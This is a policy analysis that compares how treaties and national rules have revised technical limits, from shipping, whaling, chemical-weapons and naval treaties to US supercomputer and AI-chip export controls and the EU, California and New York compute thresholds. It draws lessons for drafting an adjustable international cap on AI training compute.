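The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, found that ratification works badly for technical rules. Its 1960 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) required about two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it took effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Most governments didn't get round to accepting them, and few objected strongly enough to explain the failure.

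The replacement convention of 1974 therefore treated silence as acceptance. Under the procedure, reprinted in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, two thirds of the governments voting in IMO's safety committee adopt an amendment and set a date. The amendment counts as accepted on that date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months later. With 150 parties, the old rule required 100 governments to accept an amendment, whereas now it passes unless 51 object or the objectors meet the tonnage threshold. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

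A government that objects in time isn't bound by the new rule, but other parties no longer have to recognise its certificates on that matter, which ships carry to show they meet the rules. Shipowners who can't rely on their certificates in foreign ports have a reason to want the new rule. A government may instead exempt itself for up to a year, during which the others must keep recognising its certificates. A compute treaty could copy both provisions. For instance, it could let a state that needs time to change its law delay a new limit for a few months, and deny advanced chips to a state that rejects the limit.

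The IMO's convention on pollution from ships, MARPOL, works in much the same way. Parties have at least ten months to object, and the rule takes effect six months after that. The treaty note on the *Amendments to the Appendix to Annex V* records that a change to the rules on ships' rubbish came into force on the planned date in 2005 because nobody had objected. South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* reproduces an exception in MARPOL. When the IMO's environment committee adopts an amendment to an annex, it may require two thirds of the parties, together owning at least half of the world's tonnage, to accept it expressly.

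Almost nobody paid attention to that exception until October 2025, when governments met to consider adopting the Net-Zero Framework. The framework would limit emissions from ships' fuel and make owners who exceed the limit pay into a fund. Under the draft, the rules would take effect by tacit acceptance in late 2027, and the first year of monitoring would start in January 2028. Some states then proposed express acceptance instead. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by a shipowners' association, explains that this would have made the starting date uncertain and might have prevented the framework from taking effect at all. Some of the framework's fixed dates could also have passed before the rules were in force. The delegates never voted on the procedure, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn and a majority agreed to stop for a year.

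The delay didn't produce an agreement. By November 2026 several delegations were arguing that compulsory payments didn't belong in that part of MARPOL, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). In December governments approved only an outline for further talks. The outline leaves the new emission targets undecided and would let companies that miss them invest in their own projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) gives 2029 as the earliest likely date for the measures.

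Tacit acceptance solves the problem of governments that agree to a change but do nothing, but it can't help when too few agree, since a two-thirds majority still has to adopt the change. The dispute also suggests that states will tolerate an easy procedure for routine updates but fight over its use for major decisions. Lowering a compute cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP changes a single digit, but it could shut down a state's largest AI projects. Unless the treaty text clearly extends the fast procedure to reductions of that size, the affected states will argue that it doesn't apply.

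The parties also made a tactical mistake in October 2025 by packaging three uncontroversial changes, including a new low-emission zone in the north-east Atlantic, with the Net-Zero Framework. The adjournment delayed the whole package. A meeting that revises a compute limit would be wise to vote on that change separately.

### Opting out: the whaling schedule

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) sets catch limits and seasons in an annex called the "schedule". Three quarters of the members voting can change it. The change takes effect 90 days after notification, which is very fast for a treaty. If any government objects within that time, the other governments get another 90 days to object. The change then binds only the governments that haven't objected.

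The convention sets no penalty for objecting, and the states with the largest fleets took advantage of this. For the 1973–74 season, Japan and the Soviet Union objected to a limit of 5,000 minke whales in the Antarctic and caught more. They accepted the next season's limits under pressure from American law, after the United States had taken the first formal step toward restricting imports of their fish.

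In 1982 the members voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, Japan again under American pressure. Norway kept its objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and now sets its own quotas. Japan left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

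This partly worked, since most whaling states did stop, and the majority might not have dared to vote for zero if the convention had forced Norway and Japan to choose between obeying and leaving at once. But the opt-out excuses precisely the states whose behaviour the rule is meant to change. That could be a bigger problem for AI, because one state that trains a dangerous model might cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint, whereas a few objectors that catch hundreds of whales a year don't.

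### Updating a technical list: the chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) separates political changes from technical ones. An ordinary amendment under its Article XV fails if a single party votes against it. Changes to the convention's three schedules, which list chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection, follow an easier procedure. A party sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 states, must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council favours the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the annual conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect after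 180 days and binds every party.

One objector can therefore delay a change but can't block it. This procedure is stricter toward objectors than the shipping conventions and much stricter than the whaling convention, even though it applies to national security.

The parties first used the procedure for changing the schedules after someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent the schedules didn't list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents in October 2018, and Russia then made its own proposal. Neither proposal passed through a lack of objections, so both went to the conference, which adopted them by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal. That was quick for a list that nobody had changed since the convention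 came into force in 1997, but at g = 6 a compute cap would have become outdated by a factor of about 20 in the same time.

The delay in updating the schedules did not leave a gap in the prohibition, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The attack in Salisbury was therefore already illegal. The schedules determine what governments declare and inspectors check. A compute treaty could likewise prohibit the development of certain dangerous capabilities and use a compute threshold to decide where inspectors look. An outdated threshold would then weaken inspections without legalising anything. This prohibition would be harder to apply than the chemical one, because a chemical laboratory can identify a nerve agent, but developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it.

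Article XV allows the easy procedure for most of the annexes only on "matters of an administrative or technical nature", which invites disputes about what counts as technical. For the chemical schedules, the negotiators removed this condition and made every change eligible. A similar provision would prevent opponents of a lower cap from exploiting an open choice between procedures, as opponents of the Net-Zero Framework were able to do.

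### Escape clauses: the naval treaties

Naval limits had to allow for powerful states that stayed outside them, a problem mostly absent from the other cases. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan limited the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy didn't accept those limits. Under Article 21, known as the "escalator clause", a party that thought an outsider's shipbuilding endangered its security could increase its own tonnage. It had to tell the others how much it needed and why, and they could then increase theirs in proportion.

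Japan walked out of the next conference, and the United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty without it in 1936. The treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. The gun limit would rise automatically if any power that had signed the earlier Washington treaty hadn't agreed to the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose to 16 inches, as the treaty specified.

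The weight limit had a more flexible escape clause. If an outsider built a ship above the limit, a party could exceed the limit as far as its security required. It first had to notify the others, and for three months all of them would try to keep the excess small. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan for an assurance that it wasn't building larger ships, and Japan declined. The three governments gave notice at the end of March and on 30 June signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

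The procedure worked well in that the parties acted together, kept to their timetable and agreed on a new number. But that number was far too low to match the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons that Japan was already building in secret. The treaty partners didn't know this and had to guess from Japan's silence. The limits lost their effect after the war began in 1939.

The clause was needed because a state won't accept a limit that leaves it helpless against an outsider. But it suits battleships better than AI. A second large navy can deter the first, so raising the limit restored some balance. If the danger of a very large training run is that nobody can control the result, as MIRI fears, a second such run adds to the danger. An escape clause in a compute treaty could allow other responses to an outsider's run, such as cutting off the outsider's supply of chips, before it allows the parties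 to train larger models. States that mainly fear falling behind a rival would probably insist on the naval version.

### The choices a drafter faces

How fast a change takes effect depends heavily on the procedure. The table shows how outdated a cap would become between the vote and when it takes effect if efficiency improved sixfold a year.

| Change | Time from adoption to effect | Ageing at g = 6 |
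|---|---|---|
| Whaling limits, without objections | 3 months from notification | 1.6-fold |
| Chemical schedules, 2019 | 6 months | 2.6-fold |
| CFC limits, London 1990 | 8 months | 3.4-fold |
| CFC limits, Copenhagen 1992 | 10 months | 4.4-fold |
| Shipping rules, tacit acceptance | 18 to 24 months | 15- to 36-fold |
| HFC limits, Kigali 2016 | 26 months, for the first states | about 50-fold |

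Even under the fast procedures, a cap is out of date on its first day unless the parties vote for the number they'll need later. Suppose a new limit takes effect six months after the vote and has to last a year. To block models as capable as those 10^24 FLOP could train on the day of the vote, the parties should set the limit at about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, the ageing formula's value after 18 months.

**Starting a review.** The simplest way to start a review is on a fixed schedule, because no party has to accuse another. The Montreal Protocol's four-year interval would be useless for compute, since g = 6 means a factor of 1,300 over four years. An annual review is little burden if the parties may leave the number unchanged. They will also want a way to respond to a sudden discovery between meetings, and MIRI's draft includes a 30-day emergency change for this.

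**Advice.** The Montreal Protocol's panels advise and the governments decide, so a panel can report an unwelcome result without imposing it on anyone. The panels may take a year, though, so the OPCW's 60-day evaluation is a better model for a field that changes as fast as AI. Many of the people who can estimate g also work for the companies under the limit. A panel could use their data but exclude them from drawing its conclusions, though it would then have fewer experts to choose from.

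**Votes.** The original Montreal text required a majority that represented at least half of the parties' consumption. The London Amendment, in the text that UNEP publishes, replaced this with separate majorities among developing countries and among other countries. If a compute treaty weighted votes by computing power, a state with more than half of the world's chips could block any change alone. If each state had one equal vote, countries without large data centres could set the limit for countries that have them, and the large AI powers would be unlikely to join. Requiring separate majorities among states with and without large AI industries would avoid both results. But if only two or three states had large AI industries, each of them would nearly have a veto.

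There is a strong case for making a new cap binding on states that object to it, because they are likely to be the ones that can train the largest models. Opt-outs are less of a problem for a trigger. If one state goes on reporting only runs above the old number, the others lose some information, but nobody gains permission to do anything dangerous. In either case a state can still leave the treaty, so a binding vote that goes against a major AI power may only lead it to withdraw instead of objecting.

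Shipowners need long notice of a new rule because they have to order new equipment and sometimes new ships. Structural changes usually apply only to ships begun after the rule takes effect. With three months' notice of a new compute cap, developers could finish most of the training runs under way, and the treaty could let them finish the rest. This exemption would need to be limited to runs started before the vote, or developers would hurry to start large runs before the cap applied.

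**Deadlock.** In most treaties, the old number stays if the parties can't agree on a new one. With a compute cap, this favours states that want a weaker cap, because they only have to prevent a decision. Under the original Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the 50 per cent step would apply in 1998 unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A compute treaty could similarly reduce its cap threefold each year unless the parties voted to stop the reduction. If the cap needed to fall sixfold each year, it would then be only twice as high as it should be after one year of deadlock, and four times as high after two.

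The Montreal Protocol's original text made it harder to cancel that cut than to adopt a new one, which needed support from parties accounting for only half of consumption. This rule suits anyone who, like MIRI, would rather set a cap too low than too high. It also makes an early mistake more harmful, so states that know they'll never get a reduction reversed may hold out for a high starting number. The same rule would be inconvenient for a trigger that has to rise as frontier compute grows.

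### Do adjustable numbers weaken a commitment?

Critics of flexible limits say that each review lets governments that lost the last argument try again, and that companies will lobby before every meeting. Firms may also delay the investments that compliance requires if they think the rule could soon change. The shipping talks support these criticisms. Governments approved the Net-Zero Framework in April 2025, and twenty months later they were discussing a weaker version. A campaigner at the environmental group Opportunity Green told Carbon Brief that the new text lacked the certainty the industry needed to invest in cleaner fuels.

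Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, has argued since 2001 that states often can't reach an agreement unless it is flexible. States that don't know how a treaty will turn out for them are reluctant to bind themselves permanently, but they may sign if they can learn from a trial period and renegotiate. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which some non-nuclear states would accept only with a limited term. It ran for 25 years at first, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. In a later study of a random sample of treaties, she found that states were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they faced more uncertainty.

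The legal scholar Laurence Helfer makes a related argument about the right to withdraw, which he compares to insurance. A state may accept stricter obligations if it can leave when things go badly. He also accepts the critics' point that an easy exit lets powerful states demand concessions by threatening to leave, and makes other states less willing to rely on them.

This research mainly explains why governments write flexible terms. It gives much less evidence on whether flexible limits hold up better than rigid ones, and the treaties here had mixed results. CFC limits became stricter at successive meetings, while shipping rules got weaker. For compute, though, a rigid number would offer less stability than the critics assume, because a fixed cap allows more capable models as methods improve, even if nobody amends it.

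Drafters can reduce the pressure by limiting what each meeting may decide. The treaty could fix the purpose of the cap permanently and let a vote lower the number by at most a factor of ten a year, which matches Epoch AI's best guess for g, or raise it by at most a factor of two. Larger changes would need an ordinary amendment and ratification.

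## Compute limits that governments have already had to revise

No treaty limits AI compute yet, but governments have been revising their own limits on computing power since the early 1990s. The United States has repeatedly changed its export limits on supercomputers and AI chips, and the European Union is under pressure to change its limit for AI models. None of these changes needed ratification by other countries, so they show how governments revise limits when the procedure is fairly easy.

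The hardware limits are based on how fast a machine works, while the model limits are based on the total operations used in training. Formally, they are all triggers, since a company that exceeds one needs a licence or takes on extra duties. But a trigger works as a cap if the government refuses nearly every licence, as the United States did for a time with exports of its best AI chips to China.

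### Supercomputers: from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The United States restricted exports of fast computers because a buyer could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The rules measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which the exporter calculated from the machine's design. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the 1992 limit as 195 MTOPS.

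| Decision | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers, 12,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The first two figures defined a "supercomputer". The later ones are the speeds above which a company needed a licence to sell a computer to countries such as China, India and Russia, so the series isn't strictly comparable. The limit rose 974-fold in ten years, an average of about one doubling a year, but the changes were uneven. The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 for more than three years and then rose 27-fold in two and a half.

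Most of the early changes came too late. In 1997 the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency that ran the controls, told Congress that the 195 MTOPS limit was "clearly outdated" when President Clinton took office in 1993. Technology soon overtook the 1994 limits as well. The bureau had wanted a higher limit in 1994 but needed Japan's agreement, because the two countries made most of the world's supercomputers and coordinated their sales. The bureau's *Computers* (1994), the rule that set the limit at 1,500, records that the United States was still seeking 2,000.

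Raising a limit too late mainly wastes effort. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many ordinary office machines would have needed a licence under the limit of 7,000. After the 1996 rules took effect, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. When a compute cap should fall instead, revising it late permits too much.

### A waiting period longer than the life of the number

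In 1997 Congress made the limit on computer exports harder to raise. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997) reports that Clinton signed the new rules in November, as part of a defence bill, after American computers had reached weapons institutes in Russia and China without licences. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the riskier countries, and the sale needed a licence if another department objected within ten days. The president could raise this notification level, but the change took effect only 180 days after he had sent Congress a report justifying it.

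By then the government was reviewing its limits about every six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. The waiting period was therefore as long as the interval between changes. In October 2000 the licence limit rose to 28,000, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. Meanwhile Congress had cut the wait to 60 days, and in January the government raised the licence limit again, to 85,000. The notification level rose to match on 20 March. According to the dates in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006), the 28,000 notification level took six months to take effect and lasted 22 days.

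The regulations also contained many secondary limits tied to computer speed, some of which officials never updated. They raised the main limit several times but left a figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on processing times unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security (the agency's name since 2002) acknowledged in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that this figure had been "repeatedly overlooked". A treaty could avoid this problem by defining its secondary limits as fractions of the main one. For instance, MIRI's trigger could be one hundredth of the cap instead of a separate 10^22 FLOP.

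### Reasons supplied by the industry

The 1997 law also required a presidential report to state to what extent foreign companies already sold computers between the old limit and the new one, list all military uses of such computers, and assess how those uses would affect American security. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reviewed the justifications and found them inadequate each time.

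The GAO had already criticised the increase of January 1996, which relied on a Stanford University study that concluded computers up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. The GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for this conclusion. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, when the same study concluded that machines below 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were impossible to control. The auditors' own enquiries suggested that China and Russia could not easily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries.

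The increase to 190,000 MTOPS is the best-documented case. It began in August 2001 with a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group. In December the president's report to Congress predicted that servers performing at close to 190,000 MTOPS, each with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would be widely available by early 2002. It named ten companies that would make them. The GAO asked all ten and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only one, Unisys, was producing such a server by May 2002. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one.

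The Commerce Department had looked at the manufacturers' websites but hadn't formally studied foreign availability, which senior officials said they lacked the resources to do. Little trade was at stake, since companies had applied for only 16 licences for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more in 2001, and the department had approved all but one. Defence officials told the auditors that the new level was "driven by the market" and by what the administration thought it could control. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs, so it's hard to see which military uses the new limit still restricted.

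The government reasonably replied that buyers could get around any limit on single machines by connecting many small ones. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had itself reported that such clusters reached 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. But clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without the manufacturer's software people had to do much of the work by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis also concluded that a cluster wasn't equivalent to a single fast computer. So the old limit still had some effect when the government gave it up, at least a year before the competition it expected had arrived.

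Industry had influenced the numbers from the start. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced exactly the limits that lobbyists had requested during six weeks of meetings, according to *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, a trade-press report reprinted by Tech Insider. The new limits may still have been right, since the old limit of 195 MTOPS was obsolete. Computer makers know best what they will sell next year, but they also profit from a higher limit, and the government repeatedly accepted their forecasts without checking them. The auditors could do little about this, because they reported after the decision and their recommendations weren't binding.

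### When the unit stopped working

By 2000 the unit of measurement, MTOPS, was also a problem. It counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly for video and sound, so it overstated their value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also rated ordinary machines as equal to vector supercomputers, whose specialised designs suited many weapons calculations much better.

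In April 2006 the bureau replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops. The new formula counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers and multiplies a vector processor's speed by 0.9 and any other processor's by 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a machine with vector processors reached at about 0.83 trillion operations a second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. The government chose this level partly because it saw no point in restricting what China could make itself, and China had already built powerful clusters from ordinary parts.

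Governments took much longer to admit that MTOPS had failed than to replace it. The Stanford study called it a poor measure in 1995, and government and industry experts told the GAO in 2000 that it was no longer valid. Several alternatives had been available since 1999, but each either was hard to define or required manufacturers to disclose more secrets. The limit was still set in MTOPS and went up four times between the start of 2000 and 2002, though few specialists still defended the unit. In April 2005 the United States proposed a replacement to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, and the group agreed in December.

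Total training compute could become outdated as a measure in the same way. A FLOP limit normally counts operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers equally, although chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast. A training total also leaves out the computation a model uses when answering, so revising the limit doesn't address it.

### AI chips designed to fall below the line

The 2006 formula left out calculations on short numbers, which later became the main work of AI chips. The United States therefore needed another measure when it restricted sales of these chips to China in October 2022. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip needed a licence if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. NVIDIA's A100 needed a licence because it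 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connections run at exactly 600 GB/s.

About a month later NVIDIA introduced the A800 for China, essentially the same chip with its connections slowed to 400 GB/s. It then made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The H800 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, more than three times the performance limit, but it didn't need a licence because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both the performance and connection-speed limits. Slower connections mainly matter when many chips work together, and skilled engineers can partly compensate for them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times MIRI's proposed cap.

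The government closed this gap a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which ignored connection speed. Any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did smaller chips from 1,600 upward with at least 5.92 points of performance per square millimetre. This density test was meant to stop buyers from building a powerful system out of many small, dense chips. Milder requirements applied from 2,400, or from 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

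NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, scored 148 × 16 = 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, just below both lines of that lower band. It calculated far more slowly than the H100 but had faster memory. A model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly to answer a question, so the H20 lost much less speed in answering questions than in training. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, and in July it promised to grant the licences.

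A company that designs a product to fit the rules isn't cheating, and some of this was predictable because engineers could design to a published number. But each redesign exposed something the rule didn't measure, connection speed in one case and memory in the other. A compute limit leaves similar gaps, such as distillation and, depending on the counting rules, synthetic data.

### The 10^26 rule that never applied

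In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration also tried to control the export of trained models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights (trained parameters) of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models weaker than the best of these, since restricting exports can't keep a capability from people who already have its equal. The exemption in effect indexed the limit to the best open model, because each stronger open model would have exempted more closed models without anyone changing the 10^26 figure.

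This design would have been a useful test, but it never took effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it, arguing that it burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Most of that criticism concerned the framework's other half, which limited how many chips each group of countries could buy. The weight rule was abandoned along with the rest of the framework, much as the low-emission zone was lost along with the Net-Zero Framework in the shipping talks.

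### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, as the legal news service JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the formal rule 38 days later, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips above the 2023 limits still need a licence, but the bureau now decides case by case, rather than presuming refusal, for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

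In 2026 the government fitted these ceilings closely to chips that companies already sold. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 and moves 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, the other chip named in the rule, performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 20,900, and moves 6,000 GB/s. In 2022 and 2023, the government had set the limits first, and Nvidia had then designed chips to fit under them.

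The rule does prevent a repeat of the A800. It covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, so a new chip designed to score 20,999 wouldn't qualify. Applicants must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. These conditions guard against chips designed to fall just under the limit much better than another formula would.

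The rule also limits quantity, which the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 didn't. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. This partly addresses the problem of clusters, because a data centre's computing power depends on the number of chips as well as their speed. But the cap could still allow large shipments. If American customers bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, which at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

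The bureau says the change serves national security by supporting American leadership in AI. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controls should evolve with technology and that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". This argument is partly commercial, but it is also strategic, since Chinese developers who use American chips may put less money into Chinese ones. The fee gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. The rule doesn't estimate how much more compute Chinese developers would have, so readers can't check whether the gain is worth it. Congress had at least required a written assessment of that kind for supercomputers.

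### The European Union's 10^25

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the limit or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception, but the duties for systemic-risk models apply if the Commission isn't convinced.

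The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, data, test results and reach, including whether at least 10,000 business users in the EU have registered for it. This makes the limit less rigid than the chip rules, because a developer who stops just short of it can still have its model designated. The power to do this matters because compute estimates are allowed to be off by 30 per cent, so a run that took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported as 0.98 × 10^25, which is below the limit.

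Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is as fast as the quickest treaty procedures. But the article sets no date for a review and doesn't define when a change is necessary, so in practice the Commission decides whether to start the process.

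The limit dates from the negotiations of late 2023, when only a few models exceeded it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it, from 12 developers. France and Germany have asked for a higher limit to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The French developer Mistral, for example, has an obvious interest in a higher limit, since its Large 2 model took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also support revising the limit and adding a mechanism for rebutting the presumption, although the Act already contains a narrow one.

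Support for revising the limit isn't only commercial, since it includes Bengio, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The legal argument is fairly strong because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is now 50 times the limit. If the regulator has to examine dozens of models, it may also have less time for the few most likely to be dangerous.

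The case against raising the limit depends on what it is for. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, it increased about 43-fold between December 2023 and April 2026, which suggests a new limit of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Over the same 28 months, better methods multiplied what a given amount of compute can achieve by about 13 at g = 3 and 66 at g = 6. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would then match one that took between 1.3 × 10^26 and 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. If the 2023 model deserved testing because of what it could do, so does the newer one, even if it is no longer near the frontier. Supporters of a higher limit can answer that society has had time to adapt to such abilities, which may be true of essay writing but is less convincing for help with cyberattacks.

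If the Commission raised the limit, it could in principle cover this gap by designating risky models below the new limit one by one. But according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's internal priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute limit, while work on the criteria for systemic risk was postponed. The criteria should come first, because a higher limit would make them more important.

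Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing the limit, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens more models were due to pass the limit within months. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules only in August 2026, when the number was already more than two and a half years old. It had some reason to hesitate, since companies that have prepared for one limit want it to stay the same. It also preferred to keep the change separate from the wider reform of EU digital rules, which is sensible given how bundling affected the shipping and chip measures. Still, the delay shows that a quick procedure for changing the limit achieves little if nobody is required to start it.

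### A review date without the power to act

California chose almost the reverse arrangement. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. But only the legislature can change them, so a recommended change could be delayed for a whole session or never pass.

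New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 operations. In the version that legislators first passed, a frontier model also had to have cost more than $100 million in compute, so the limit would have risen automatically as computation got cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million, which means $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, $100 million would buy 2.9 × 10^26 by 2026. This form of indexing is convenient because accountants can check the cost and legislators don't have to vote on each increase. However, the limit would only double while frontier compute grew 25-fold, and a developer that gets its chips cheaply would stay exempt for longer.

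The first version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A limit based only on compute misses such models. Amendments negotiated with Governor Hochul then brought the law closer to California's and replaced the spending test for developers with a test of $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test spares small companies but has little to do with risk, because a well-funded start-up can train a very large model before it sells anything.

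A treaty could combine California's fixed date with the Commission's power to act. Every year the responsible body would have to either change the limit or publish its reasons for keeping it, and the decision would take effect without new legislation. The parties would still need to guard against forecasts like the one of 2001, which they could do by making an increase provisional when it relies on an industry prediction. If the prediction failed, the old limit would return. Under this rule, the supercomputer limit would have gone back to 85,000 MTOPS in the summer of 2002, once it was clear that nine of the ten companies weren't making the machine.

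## Limits on deployment and on how compute is used

A limit on training compute no longer applies once a run has finished. The developer can then run the model on any number of chips, sell it to anyone, or use it to help build the next model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) therefore lists inference as a loophole in training thresholds, along with fine-tuning, distillation and enlarging existing models.

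AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "pacing" this automated research, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Several groups have since proposed limits that would apply inside a company, either after a training run or alongside it.

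### What each limit would count

A limit on access restricts a model's users or its permitted uses. A company might sell a model to everyone but let only vetted security firms use its hacking abilities. This reduces misuse without slowing development, because the company can keep using the full model internally. Holding back public releases doesn't slow development either, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, but it does slow imitators. The article puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

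A limit on total inference would count FLOP, or hours on H100-equivalents. Processing a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, so a model's inference compute exceeds its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the largest Llama 3 model, that is about 47 trillion tokens. Total inference is a poor measure of danger, because the same number of operations could answer schoolchildren's questions or run thousands of automated AI researchers. Capping it would also restrict the ordinary use of existing models, which most of the new proposals try to protect.

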